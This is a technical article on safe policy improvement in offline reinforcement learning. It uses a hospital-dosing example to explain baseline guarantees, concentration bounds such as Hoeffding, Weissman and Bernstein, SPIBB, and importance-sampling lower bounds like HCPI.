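# Safe policy improvement: learning a better policy from data without falling below a known baseline

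## Improving a policy already in use, from recorded data

Safe policy improvement is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions under uncertainty. Someone already runs a system by a known decision rule and has recorded what happened. Using only that record, an algorithm must compute a new rule that, with high probability, has at least as high an expected return as the old one. "Safe" refers only to this comparison.

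Suppose a hospital adjusts the dose of a drug every morning according to a protocol. It has several years of records showing each patient's condition, the dose, the condition the next day and the eventual outcome. Doctors usually follow the protocol but occasionally depart from it. It may well be possible to learn a better protocol from these records, but the hospital cannot experiment on patients to find out. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, describe companies and investors in the same position. Deploying an untested policy is risky, so managers usually forbid it unless someone can guarantee its performance relative to the policy in use. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, add that outcomes in crop management or clinical tests may take several years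 to assess. A bad update could stay in use all that time.

### The decision process and the record of it

The usual mathematical model of such a situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the system is in a state s (the patient's condition), the decision-maker takes an action a (a dose) and receives a reward r(s,a), and the system moves to a next state s' with probability P(s'|s,a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives, for each state, the probability π(a|s) of taking each action. The baseline policy, π_b, is the one already in use, which in the hospital is the protocol together with the doctors' occasional departures from it.

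The return of a policy π, written ρ(π, P), is the expected value of the discounted sum of rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … when the decision-maker follows π and the transition probabilities are P. We take an expected value because transitions are random, which makes the sum random too. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count less. At γ = 0.95, a reward twenty steps away counts for about 36 per cent as much as an immediate one. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), here 20, which people often read as a planning horizon.

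The value function V(s) is the same expectation when starting from state s. It satisfies a recursion in which the value of taking action a in state s and then following π is r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s'), where the sum runs over all next states s'. If P were known, finding the best policy would be routine. One standard method starts with arbitrary values, replaces each V(s) with the highest value of this expression over all actions, and repeats until the values converge.

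But the hospital does not know the true probabilities, P*. It has a dataset D of recorded transitions, from which it can count. If N(s,a) is the number of times action a occurred in state s, and N(s,a,s') the number of times state s' followed, then the estimated model is

P̂(s'|s,a) = N(s,a,s') / N(s,a).

Offline, or batch, reinforcement learning computes a policy from a fixed dataset, with no further contact with the environment. If a state-action pair never occurs in that dataset, the fraction of times it led to each next state is undefined. An online learner that overrates an action will eventually try it and discover the error. *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Simão, 2023) points out that an offline learner gets no such feedback before someone deploys its policy.

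### How a lucky action wins

The obvious procedure, which Laroche and colleagues call Basic RL, is to treat P̂ as if it were P* and compute the best policy for it. The resulting policy can perform very badly, as a very small example shows.

In a simple example, doctors treat one condition by choosing once between a standard dose and a double dose. The reward is 1 if the patient recovers and 0 otherwise, so a policy's return is its recovery rate. The true recovery rate is 0.6 with the standard dose and 0.3 with the double dose. The doctors give the standard dose 99 times in 100, so the baseline's true return is 0.99 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.597.

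| Dose | True recovery rate | Patients on record | Recoveries on record | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.60 | 200 | 121 | 0.605 |
| Double | 0.30 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |

Two patients received the double dose and both happened to recover, so the optimiser chooses a policy that gives it to everybody, with a predicted return of 1.00. The true return of this policy is 0.30, about half that of the hospital's previous policy.

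Two lucky recoveries have a probability of 0.3², or 9 per cent. But if the hospital treats twenty such conditions, each with an inferior dose that doctors have tried twice, the chance that at least one of these doses has a perfect record is 1 − 0.91²⁰, or about 85 per cent. Each estimate is unbiased, but the action with the highest estimate is disproportionately often one whose estimate is too high, and large errors occur where observations are few.

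A longer record does not always help, either. Suppose for simplicity that the hospital knows the standard dose's rate of 0.6 exactly and never picks a dose it has no record of. After ten patients, probably none has received the double dose, and the chance that the optimiser wrongly picks it is about 3 per cent. After two hundred patients, the chance is about 15 per cent. It falls below 1 per cent only with two thousand patients, when about twenty have received the double dose.

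Laroche and colleagues observed something similar on a five-by-five grid, where an agent heads for the opposite corner and a quarter of its moves go astray. The baseline had a return of 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. They drew 100,000 datasets at each size and trained a policy on each. Basic RL beat the baseline on average, but its average return did not rise steadily with dataset size and stayed well below the optimum, because training fairly often produced catastrophic policies. They attribute this to the baseline taking some actions very rarely, so that even large datasets contain state-action pairs observed only once or twice. A second experiment on the same grid, in which a uniformly random policy collected the data, supports this explanation. The average return no longer varied erratically with dataset size, and Basic RL was safe with 100 or more trajectories.

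### The guarantee

What the hospital wants from an algorithm is a policy π that satisfies

ρ(π, P*) ≥ ρ(π_b, P*) − ζ, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Both returns are defined in the true environment, P*, so they cannot be computed exactly and must be bounded instead. The margin ζ is the shortfall that the hospital will tolerate, in the same units as the return. In the example, ζ = 0.02 means two fewer recoveries per hundred patients. The failure probability δ is the chance, say 0.05, that the inequality does not hold. Petrik and colleagues define a safe policy without any margin, as one whose true return is no worse than the baseline's. Most proven results either need a positive ζ or include a safety test that may require the user to keep the baseline.

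The baseline policy always satisfies the guarantee, because if π = π_b, the inequality holds for any ζ ≥ 0 and any δ, in any environment. As Simão notes, an algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the old policy counts as safe. Since safety alone doesn't require any improvement, the aim is to maximise the return among the policies that satisfy the guarantee, improving on the baseline only as far as the data justify. In the example, with two patients on the double dose, the data don't justify using it more often.

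The guarantee also applies to a single policy change made using a fixed dataset. Methods that improve a policy in small steps and collect new data after each step address a different problem, because they can use the new data to correct earlier mistakes.

### Four aims that resemble it

One could instead require a return above a fixed number. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, compute a safe return estimate, which with probability 1 − δ does not exceed the policy's true return. A hospital that must reach a recovery rate of 0.7 needs such an estimate, because a proof that the new protocol is no worse than the old one, at 0.597, does not show that it reaches 0.7. A comparison with the old policy can be more useful when the records leave it unclear how quickly patients deteriorate under any treatment. That uncertainty lowers the provable return of every policy, but the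 difference between two policies may still be fairly clear. Petrik and colleagues use the fact that errors in the model often affect the old and the new policy alike, and then largely cancel in the comparison.

Near-optimality is a stronger demand. If π* is the best policy in the true environment and π comes within ζ of it, then

ρ(π, P*) ≥ ρ(π*, P*) − ζ ≥ ρ(π_b, P*) − ζ,

because no baseline can beat π*. Near-optimality thus implies safety. The converse fails, since the baseline in the grid experiment is perfectly safe and loses a third of the attainable return. The stronger demand also costs more data, because Basic RL comes close to the optimum only if the data cover every state-action pair well, including those that the baseline sensibly avoids.

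For the policy that is optimal in the estimated model, Petrik and colleagues bound the loss against the true optimum by 2γR_max/(1 − γ)² times the largest model error at any state-action pair, where R_max is the largest absolute reward. The model error is the total absolute difference between estimated and true transition probabilities, and it cannot exceed 2. In all the experiments of Laroche and colleagues, the bound on the largest error was exactly 2. With γ = 0.95 and R_max = 1, this gives a limit on the loss of 1,520, which is uninformative because no two policies in such a problem can differ in return by more than 40. Petrik and colleagues state that this policy need not be safe.

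Avoiding dangerous states is a separate problem, because a policy can raise the mean return and still lead some patients into a condition that the hospital wants to prevent entirely.

Finally, the guarantee does not mean that every patient will have a good outcome. Simão distinguishes uncertainty due to the randomness of the environment from uncertainty due to ignorance of P*, which more data can reduce. Because of the first kind, even a hospital that knew P* exactly would see 40 per cent of its patients fail to recover on the standard dose. Safe policy improvement deals with the second kind. Besides the average, Laroche and colleagues report the mean performance over the worst 1 per cent of runs, where a run consists of drawing a dataset, training a policy on it and evaluating that policy's mean return. Their measure therefore reflects bad luck in the data, not bad luck for an individual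 patient.

### What the probability ranges over

"With probability at least 1 − δ" can mean two things, which Petrik and Russell distinguish. In the frequentist reading, the dataset is random and the guarantee is conditional on P*, whereas in the Bayesian reading, P* is random and the guarantee is conditional on the dataset.

On the frequentist reading, suppose the hospital collected its records a thousand times, each time under the same protocol and with the same true probabilities, and ran the same algorithm on each set. With δ = 0.05, the algorithm would return an acceptable policy for at least about 950 of the sets. This must hold for every P* that the assumptions allow, because the true one is unknown. The guarantee is therefore a property of the algorithm and does not give the probability that the policy computed from the hospital's actual records is acceptable.

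Suppose an algorithm returns the baseline for 90 per cent of possible datasets, a better policy for 5 per cent, and a worse one for the remaining 5 per cent. It meets the guarantee at δ = 0.05, yet half of the changes it makes do harm. A manager who takes the frequentist guarantee to mean that a proposed change is 95 per cent likely to be safe has therefore misread it.

The Bayesian reading lets the hospital bound the probability that the new policy falls short, given its records. The hospital must first state a prior, a probability distribution over the models it considers possible before seeing the data. The data turn the prior into a posterior, and the guarantee is that the models under which the new policy falls short have a total posterior probability of at most δ.

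The best-known formulation of this kind is the percentile criterion of Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*. They start from the observation that a strategy computed from estimated parameters often performs very differently from what its designer expected. Their criterion asks for the policy π and the largest number y such that

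Pr( ρ(π, P) ≥ y | D ) ≥ 1 − δ.

With δ = 0.05, this scores a policy by the return that it reaches in all but the worst 5 per cent of models, weighted by the posterior. A small δ makes the choice pessimistic and a large one makes it optimistic. Delage and Mannor, in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, accordingly describe the criterion as capturing a trade-off between the two attitudes. Laroche and colleagues adapt it to the comparison with a baseline. They maximise the posterior mean of ρ(π, P) subject to

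Pr( ρ(π, P) ≥ ρ(π_b, P) − ζ | D ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where both returns come from the same randomly drawn model P. The criterion is easy to write down and hard to optimise. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) notes that the optimisation problem is NP-hard, which means that no one knows an algorithm that solves it in general without its running time exploding as the problem grows.

The two patients on the double dose show how the readings differ. Suppose the standard dose's recovery rate is known to be 0.6, and the double dose has a uniform prior, under which every recovery rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After two recoveries out of two, the posterior probability that the double dose is worse is 0.6³, about 22 per cent. That is far above δ = 0.05, so the hospital should not switch. If every patient on the double dose recovered, the hospital would need five such patients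 before switching.

If the hospital adds to its prior the results of eight earlier patients elsewhere, of whom one recovered, the same two recoveries leave a probability of about 97 per cent that the double dose is worse. A frequentist analysis uses no prior and instead calculates how often a rule such as "switch after k recoveries out of k" would go wrong. If the double dose is in fact slightly worse than the standard one, the rule goes wrong with a probability of nearly 0.6ᵏ, so k must be at least 6 to bring this below 0.05. In practice this differs little from the five patients the Bayesian analysis required under the original prior, but the Bayesian figure changes with the prior, while the frequentist figure has to cover the least favourable case.

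Whether a theorem's bound is frequentist or Bayesian depends on its proof, and one published remark on this point needs correcting. Laroche and colleagues propose SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), which copies the baseline's action probabilities wherever the data are thin. They contrast it with methods based on importance sampling, which estimate a new policy's return by reweighting recorded trajectories. They write that importance sampling gives frequentist bounds, "while SPIBB provides Bayesian bounds".

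Their proof does not bear this out. It has a single probabilistic step: with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated transition probabilities lie within a distance ε of the true ones at every pair with at least N∧ observations, where

ε = √( (2/N∧) · log( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ ) )

and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The rest is algebra that carries ε over to the returns. For the probabilistic step they refer to an earlier proof by Petrik and colleagues, which rests on a concentration inequality, a bound on how far an average over a sample is likely to lie from its expected value. No prior appears anywhere.

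Petrik and Russell settle the interpretation, since they treat a nearly identical bound. Theirs lacks only the factor 2 inside the logarithm, which Laroche and colleagues presumably need because they also estimate the rewards. Petrik and Russell state their result as a probability over datasets given P*, which is the frequentist reading. For their Bayesian counterpart, they draw samples from the posterior for each state-action pair and look for the smallest distance that the true probabilities exceed with a posterior probability below δ/(|S||A|). SPIBB involves no such computation and needs only the counts. The remark is therefore true of the percentile criterion from which Laroche and colleagues start, but false of the theorem they prove.

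The theorem supports only a weak Bayesian reading. A guarantee that holds for every P* also holds on average over any prior, so the posterior probability of failure is at most δ when averaged over the datasets expected under that prior. For a particular dataset, it can be much higher. With δ = 0.05, it can reach one half for as many as a tenth of the datasets, and the theorem provides no way to identify them.

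The grid experiment also fits the frequentist reading, since it holds the environment fixed and redraws the data 100,000 times. In a second set of experiments, Laroche and colleagues draw a new random environment at each repetition. They therefore measure safety averaged over both environments and datasets, and an algorithm could do well on that average but still fail regularly in some environments.

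## From limited data to a bound on a policy's return

The hospital can compute returns only in its estimated model. Suppose it knows a number b such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated returns of both policies lie within b of the true ones. Then

ρ(π, P*) − ρ(π_b, P*) ≥ ρ(π, P̂) − ρ(π_b, P̂) − 2b,

and the new policy is safe if the model predicts an improvement of at least 2b − ζ. The hard part is to get a usefully small b out of the counts N(s,a).

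The running example is a problem with 25 states and 4 actions, hence 100 state-action pairs. Rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.95, so every return lies between −20 and 20. The failure probability δ is 0.05. The dataset contains 4,990 observations of each pair, or 499,000 transitions in total. Few real datasets would cover the pairs so evenly.

### From counts to model error

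One pair might be a particular dose given in a particular condition, after which a patient is better, unchanged or worse. If the true probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and the recorded frequencies are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the total absolute difference, or L1 distance, is 0.2. That is twice the 0.1 by which the record overstates the chance of getting better. With any number of next states, the L1 distance is twice the largest amount by which the record overstates the probability of any set of them.

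Hoeffding's inequality controls the overstatement for one set. It concerns the average of N independent observations that lie in an interval of width w, and it limits the probability that this average exceeds its expected value by ε or more to exp(−2Nε²/w²). Here an observation is 1 if the next state belongs to the set and 0 otherwise, so w = 1. An L1 distance of x means an overstatement of x/2 for at least one set, and for any given set this has a probability of at most exp(−Nx²/2). Leaving out the empty set and the full one, there are 2^|S| − 2 sets. The union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several events occurs is no greater than the sum of their probabilities, then gives

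Pr( ‖P̂(·|s,a) − P*(·|s,a)‖₁ ≥ x ) ≤ (2^|S| − 2) · exp(−Nx²/2).

This is the Weissman inequality, from a 2003 technical report by Weissman and colleagues. The short proof comes from Petrik and Russell, who note that the original argument gives a somewhat sharper bound.

A second union bound extends the result to all pairs, each of which may fail with probability δ/(|S||A|). Solving for x gives the model error that Petrik and colleagues use:

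e(s,a) = √( (2/N(s,a)) · log( |S||A|2^|S| / δ ) ).

The uncertainty set Ξ contains every model that differs from P̂ by at most e(s,a) at every state-action pair, and it contains P* with probability at least 1 − δ. Domain knowledge can shrink this set. Petrik and colleagues study a battery-trading problem with 1,000 state-action pairs, but they treat the physics of charging as known and estimate only the transitions between ten price levels.

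In the example, e is 0.1 and the logarithm is 24.9, of which the term 2^25 contributes 17.3, the number of pairs 4.6 and the failure probability 3.0. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 therefore raises e only to 0.108, while e is more sensitive to the number of states. For pairs with twelve or fewer observations, e exceeds its maximum meaningful value of 2, so the bound provides no information about them.

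The term 2^|S| allows every state to follow every other. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) point out in *More for Less* that this overstates the number of possible successors, and they use this to lower the count threshold that SPIBB needs. When each state-action pair has at most three successors, as in *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process* (2023), the factor is 6.

### From model error to an error in the return

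Now follow one policy π through two models, P₁ and P₂, with the same rewards. Subtract the recursion for the value function in one model from that in the other, and the difference in value at s splits into two parts. One part comes from the models' disagreement about the next state. The other is the difference in value at that next state, which splits again in the same way. Carrying this on forever gives

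ρ(π, P₁) − ρ(π, P₂) = E₁[ Σ_t γᵗ · γΔ(s_t) ], where Δ(s) = Σ_s' ( P₁(s'|s) − P₂(s'|s) ) V₂(s').

E₁ is the expectation over the states that π visits in P₁, V₂ is the value function of π in P₂, and P(s'|s) averages over the actions of π. So far this is exact. Petrik and colleagues then bound |Δ(s)| by the L1 distance times the largest absolute value that V₂ can take, R_max/(1 − γ). The result is

|ρ(π, P₁) − ρ(π, P₂)| ≤ γR_max/(1 − γ)² · Σ_s u(s) e(s),

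where u(s) is the share of discounted time that the policy spends in s, and e(s) is the model error there under the policy's actions.

The two factors of 1/(1 − γ) arise for different reasons. One reflects how much a single wrong prediction can matter, since sending a patient to the wrong next state can change all later rewards. The other is the sum of the discount weights, which appears because the model can be wrong again at every later step. In the example, an L1 error of 0.1 can shift the expected value of the next state by 0.1 × 20 = 2. Discounting reduces this to 1.9, and summing over the horizon multiplies it by 20, which gives a bound of 38 on the error in the return.

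The weights u(s) matter when the data are uneven. Suppose the policy spends 1 per cent of its discounted time at pairs that never appear in the record, where e = 2, and the rest at pairs with e = 0.1. The average error is 0.119 and the bound is 45. Using the largest error instead of the average would give 760. Either model can serve as P₁, so the hospital can choose P̂ and compute the weights itself. Petrik and colleagues' performance bound instead compares P* with an arbitrary member of Ξ. This doubles the error, because the two models may each lie e away from P̂ on opposite sides.

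A bound of 38 is close to worthless. Certifying the new policy without a margin would require a predicted improvement of 76, on a scale only 40 wide. The bound is this loose even with half a million transitions because the derivation assumes the worst at each stage. It assumes that every next state whose probability the data overstates has a value of 20, that every other next state has a value of −20, and that the resulting errors all have the same sign.

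### Bounding the expected value of the next state

Only Δ enters the exact formula, and Δ is one number per state, whereas the L1 bound controls a whole distribution. Value-function concentration bounds this number directly. For any function V, the quantity P̂V, meaning Σ P̂(s'|s,a)V(s'), is simply the average of V over the N recorded next states. If V is fixed before anyone sees the data, Hoeffding's inequality applies to it as it stands. With a union bound over the pairs and over the two signs of the error, all pairs satisfy

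|(P̂ − P*)V| ≤ w · √( log(2|S||A|/δ) / (2N) )

with probability at least 1 − δ, where w is the width of the range of V. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) proves this bound but puts the largest absolute value of V in place of w, which is correct only if V never changes sign. In the example w is 40, not 20, and overlooking this would halve the result.

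The one-step error is then at most 1.15, and multiplying by γ/(1 − γ) = 19 gives a return bound of about 22. In this example, both the L1 bound and the Hoeffding bound limit the one-step error to 20 · √(2L/N), where the logarithm L is 24.9 for the L1 bound and 8.3 for the Hoeffding bound. The Hoeffding bound is tighter only because its logarithm lacks the term 2^|S|. The difference grows with the number of states. With 2,500 states, L would be 1,745 for the L1 bound and 12.9 for the Hoeffding bound, and the L1 bound would be nearly twelve times as wide.

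### When the value function comes from the same data

The figure of 22 is valid for the baseline. The doctors settled on their protocol before the record existed, so its value function in the true environment is fixed. Hoeffding's inequality applies even though that function is unknown.

A bound that holds for a fixed policy can fail for a learned one, because the learned policy's V depends on the data. For a fixed V, at a state-action pair with 25 equally likely next states and 4,990 observations, Hoeffding's inequality at δ = 0.05 allows an error of 0.77. The L1 distance between P̂ and P* at this pair is typically about 0.055. If V is chosen after seeing the data, with a value of 20 for every next state that the data over-represent and −20 for the others, the error is typically about 20 × 0.055 = 1.1, and the supposed 95 per cent bound fails for nearly every dataset. No learning algorithm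 chooses V this way, but optimisation pushes the error in the same direction, as it did with the double dose. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019) point out in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* that a learned policy's return in the estimated model is a biased estimate of its true return, because the policy depends on the randomness in that model.

The obvious repair is to make the bound hold for everything the algorithm might have chosen. One way is to take a union bound over all 4^25 deterministic policies, which is valid because each policy has a fixed value function in the true environment. Another is to cover the space of value functions with a grid. With 100 grid values per state, every possible V lies within 0.2 of one of 10^50 grid functions, so a union bound over these functions, plus a small allowance for rounding, is enough. Both repairs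 bring back a logarithm proportional to |S|, and in the example both give looser bounds than the L1 bound they were meant to improve on.

The L1 bound already holds for every V at once. The error (P̂ − P*)V is linear in V, so it is largest when each state's value is at one of its two extremes. With 25 states, there are only 2^25 such corners to check. A grid would add a great many interior points that don't need checking.

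Petrik and Russell show that prior knowledge of V can reduce the number of sets of states to consider. If the states have a known order and the value never rises as a patient deteriorates, only sets of the form "condition k or worse" matter, and there are about |S| of them instead of 2^|S|. The algorithm must then keep its value functions monotone in that order.

Splitting the data needs no such assumption. The hospital learns a policy from one half of the record and estimates its return from the other. The policy is fixed relative to the second half, whatever method produced it, so the fixed-V bound applies with N = 2,495. The drawback is that the policy is learned from only half the data.

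Agarwal and colleagues found a way to use all the data. They choose one state s and alter the estimated model so that the process stops on reaching s and gives a fixed reward x. The optimal values in the altered model do not depend on any sample recorded at s, because the process ends before any action is taken there. If x equals the optimal value of s in the original estimated model, the two models have the same optimal values at every state. The learned value function therefore depends on the samples at s only through one number between −20 and 20, which a grid of 400 values approximates to within 0.05. The union bound now covers 400 functions per pair instead of 10^50. *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) refines this method by fixing the outcome of only one action at s instead of stopping the process for all of them.

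| Method | Logarithm L | Return bound | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 distance | 24.9 | 38 | Every policy |
| Fixed V, Hoeffding | 8.3 | 22 | A policy chosen before the data |
| Union over deterministic policies | 43.0 | 50 | Every deterministic policy |
| Grid over all value functions | 123.4 | 92 | Every policy |
| Monotone value function | 10.8 | 25 (against overestimates only) | Policies with a monotone value function |
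| Data split in half | 8.3 | 31 | Any policy learned from the first half |
| Stopping at s, 400 grid values | 14.3 | 31 | The optimal policy of the estimated model |

With 25 states, the better repairs improve only modestly on the L1 bound. The improvement grows with the number of states, because none of their logarithms is proportional to |S|. Agarwal and colleagues emphasise that a near-optimal policy can be found with fewer samples than there are transition probabilities to estimate, while P̂ is still a poor estimate of P*. Their argument requires a policy that is optimal, or close to it, in the estimated model, so an algorithm that deliberately stops short of that optimum, as a safe one often must, needs a different argument.

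The problem largely disappears on the Bayesian reading, because a V computed from the data is then a constant. Petrik and Russell conclude that a confidence region, which covers all policies and value functions at once, guarantees more than safety requires. Their algorithm, RSVF, alternates between solving for a cautious policy and building an uncertainty set just large enough for the value functions found so far. They tested it on a single decision with five possible next states, using 200 simulated datasets and a permitted failure rate of 5 per cent. Bounds from confidence regions never failed, so they were too wide, while those from RSVF failed about 5 per cent of the time. In complete decision problems even RSVF never failed, so its bounds were still somewhat too wide. The algorithm also needs a prior, and it may not terminate unless the user lets it fall back on ordinary confidence regions.

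### Bounds that use the variance

Hoeffding's inequality uses the full width of 40 at every pair, even where all the likely next states have nearly the same value. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, complain that this leaves "a uniformly blurred view". Bernstein's inequality uses the variance σ² of V(s') as well. In the form that *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) quotes, the average exceeds its expected value by

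√( 2σ²z/N ) + 2wz/(3N)

or more with a probability of at most e^(−z). The second term falls with N instead of √N, so with plenty of data the variance dominates.

With z = 8.3, as in the fixed-V bound, and a standard deviation of 2 at every pair, the return bound in the example drops from 22 to 3. With the largest possible standard deviation, 20, it would be 22.8, slightly worse than Hoeffding's 22. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) shows that Bernstein's inequality is stronger than Hoeffding's for errors of every size when the variance is below w²/12, which here means a standard deviation below 11.5.

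We have good reason to expect small variances. Agarwal and colleagues use a recursion for the variance of the discounted sum of rewards. From any state and action, this variance equals γ² times the variance of the next state's value, plus γ² times the expected variance of the discounted sum from the next state onward. The sum always lies between −20 and 20, which limits its variance, so the one-step variances can't be large at every step. If the standard deviation is the same at all state-action pairs, it can be at most about 6.2 in the example, which gives a return bound of 7.7.

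The number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows like 1/(1 − γ)⁴ with Hoeffding's inequality, but can grow like 1/(1 − γ)³ with Bernstein's. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Distributional Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2024) credits Azar and colleagues (2013) with observing that a Hoeffding-style bound cannot reach the best possible rate. Agarwal and colleagues reach that rate. Their theorem describes how the need for data grows, but a hospital could not use it to certify a particular policy because it contains an unspecified constant.

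The hospital also does not know σ, because σ depends on P*. It can estimate σ from the same N observations. If half of δ goes to this estimate, the sample standard deviation may differ from the true one by up to 2.4 at any pair. From an observed value of 2, the hospital can then conclude only that σ is at most 4.4, and the return bound loosens from about 3 to about 6.

### Recorded trajectories are not independent samples

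All these figures assume that someone draws N(s,a) independent samples at each state-action pair, as Petrik and colleagues state when they derive e(s,a). But in a hospital record, one day's outcome determines the patient's condition at the next sample, and the counts themselves depend on the outcomes.

Petrik and Russell say they assume only that each recorded next state follows the true transition probabilities, but their proof applies Hoeffding's inequality, which also requires independent samples and a fixed number of them. A patient's record can satisfy the stated assumption without meeting these requirements. Suppose a patient in intensive care receives the same dose every day and leaves the unit each day with probability 0.5. A record of n days then contains n − 1 stays and one departure, so the estimated probability of leaving is 1/n. Across patients, this estimate averages log 2,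 or about 0.69, instead of 0.5. Pooling many patients' records shrinks the bias, but the data still don't meet the requirements of Hoeffding's inequality.

The bounds still hold, with a larger logarithm. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses a thought experiment in which each pair has an endless list of independent next states, drawn in advance, and the nth visit to the pair reveals the nth entry. Earlier outcomes influence when a visit happens, but not what the entry is. For any fixed n, the first n entries are independent, so the Weissman inequality holds for them. A union bound over every possible count makes it hold for the actual count. In the example, a pair could have up to 499,000 observations, which adds 13.1 to the logarithm. This raises the L1 bound on the return from 38 to 47 and the fixed-V bound from 22 to 35.

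A union bound over half a million counts is looser than necessary, because neighbouring counts share almost all their data. Peeling groups the counts into ranges and applies the union bound to the ranges. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) combines peeling with Bernstein's inequality and keeps the bound small by using ranges that each end 1.12 times as high as the one before. At that ratio, about 116 ranges cover all half a million counts.

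Martingale bounds drop independence altogether. Given everything recorded up to a visit, the next state still follows P*(·|s,a), so the difference between V(s') and its expected value averages zero whatever came before. Sums of such differences form a martingale, and the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality bounds them almost as tightly as if they were independent. In a version that holds for every count n at once, the error at a pair stays below

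(w/2) · √( (2/n)(1 + 1/n) · log( |S||A|√(1 + n) / δ ) ).

*Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling* (2026) states this result without the division by n. This is presumably a misprint, since without the division the bound would not shrink to zero as data accumulate. With the division, the fixed-V bound in the example becomes 26, slightly more than 22.

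None of this makes a learned V admissible, so trajectory data need both kinds of repair. Splitting still works if the hospital assigns whole trajectories to one half or the other, since two parts of the same patient's history are not independent. For problems with a fixed number of steps, *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also uses the counts in one half to decide how many transitions to draw at random from the other, so that the sample sizes do not depend on those transitions' outcomes. Combined with Bernstein-style bounds, this achieves the best possible growth rate at every level of accuracy. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reports that model-based methods now reach such optimal rates for offline data even when samples are very scarce. The 2022 paper suggests that its splitting step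 is probably unnecessary, but leaves a sharp analysis without it as an open problem. Dropping the step would improve only the constants, but these matter to a hospital with a fixed record.

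## Testing a new policy by a lower bound on its mean return

Bounds based on a transition model have to control the error at every state-action pair, but the hospital only wants to know one number, the new protocol's mean return. It can estimate this number directly from the recorded outcomes, without modelling how patients' conditions change. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses this idea in a safe algorithm called HCPI. HCPI proposes a new policy only if a lower confidence bound on the policy's mean return, called a mean-value bound, reaches a level ρ₋ that the user has set. Otherwise it returns no solution, and the baseline stays in use.

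### Reweighting recorded trajectories

A trajectory τ is the whole record of one patient, with all states, actions and rewards. Its probability under a policy π is the probability of the first state, multiplied at every step by π(a|s) and by P*(s'|s,a). The hospital does not know P*, but P* is the same whichever policy the doctors follow. If we divide the trajectory's probability under the candidate π by its probability under the baseline π_b, all the unknown factors cancel and only the action probabilities remain:

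w(τ) = Π_t π(a_t|s_t) / π_b(a_t|s_t).

This ratio is the importance weight. Writing R(τ) for the discounted sum of rewards, we get

E_b[ w(τ)R(τ) ] = Σ_τ Pr_b(τ) · ( Pr_π(τ)/Pr_b(τ) ) · R(τ) = Σ_τ Pr_π(τ)R(τ) = ρ(π, P*),

where E_b is the expectation over trajectories that the baseline generates. The average of w(τ)R(τ) over the recorded patients is therefore an unbiased estimate of the candidate's return. This is importance sampling. It requires the hospital to know the baseline's action probabilities, and the baseline must sometimes take every action that the candidate takes. If it never takes some of them, the sum omits some trajectories. Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, his dissertation, proves that the estimate is then too low on average if no return is negative, which is an error on the safe side.

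Suppose a record has 200 patients on the standard dose and two on the double dose, and a candidate policy gives everybody the double dose. The baseline gives the double dose one time in 100, so the two patients on the double dose each have a weight of 100 and the others have a weight of 0. Both recovered, so the estimated recovery rate is 200/202 = 0.99, while the true rate is 0.30. With 202 patients, the estimate can only be a multiple of about 0.495, and it is 0 in about 55 per cent of such records. The estimate averages 0.30 across records, but it is not close to 0.30 in any single record.

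Importance sampling does not need the Markov property, so it still works if the recorded state leaves out something that matters to the patient's future. It also allows a patient's transitions to depend on each other, because each patient contributes a single number and only the patients have to be independent of one another.

Two variants reduce the variance. The first weights each reward only by the ratios up to that day, since a reward on day 3 cannot depend on doses given later. Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020) use this per-step estimator in most of their applications at Adobe because it is still unbiased, as they report in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*. The second, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This keeps the estimate within the range of the observed returns but makes it biased. In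 the example it gives 1.00, the same wrong answer as the estimated model.

### Three lower bounds

Rescale the returns to lie between 0 and 1, and let X₁, …, X_n be the weighted returns of the n patients. The hospital needs a number that lies below their expected value with probability at least 1 − δ. Hoeffding's inequality would use the full range of X, which extends to the largest possible weight. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, developed a concentration inequality for this purpose. It replaces each X with Y = min(X, c) for some threshold c. Since X is never negative, the cut can only lower the expected value, and a lower bound for Y is also valid for X. With Ȳ and σ_Y as the sample mean and standard deviation of Y, the bound is

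Ȳ − σ_Y √( 2 log(2/δ) / n ) − 7c log(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

which is Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound applied to the truncated values. A low c throws away part of the return, while a high c inflates the last term. To count the double-dose patients in full, c must be 100, and at δ = 0.05 the last term alone then exceeds 0.1 until the hospital has about 8,600 patients. HCPI chooses c on a twentieth of the data and computes the bound on the rest.

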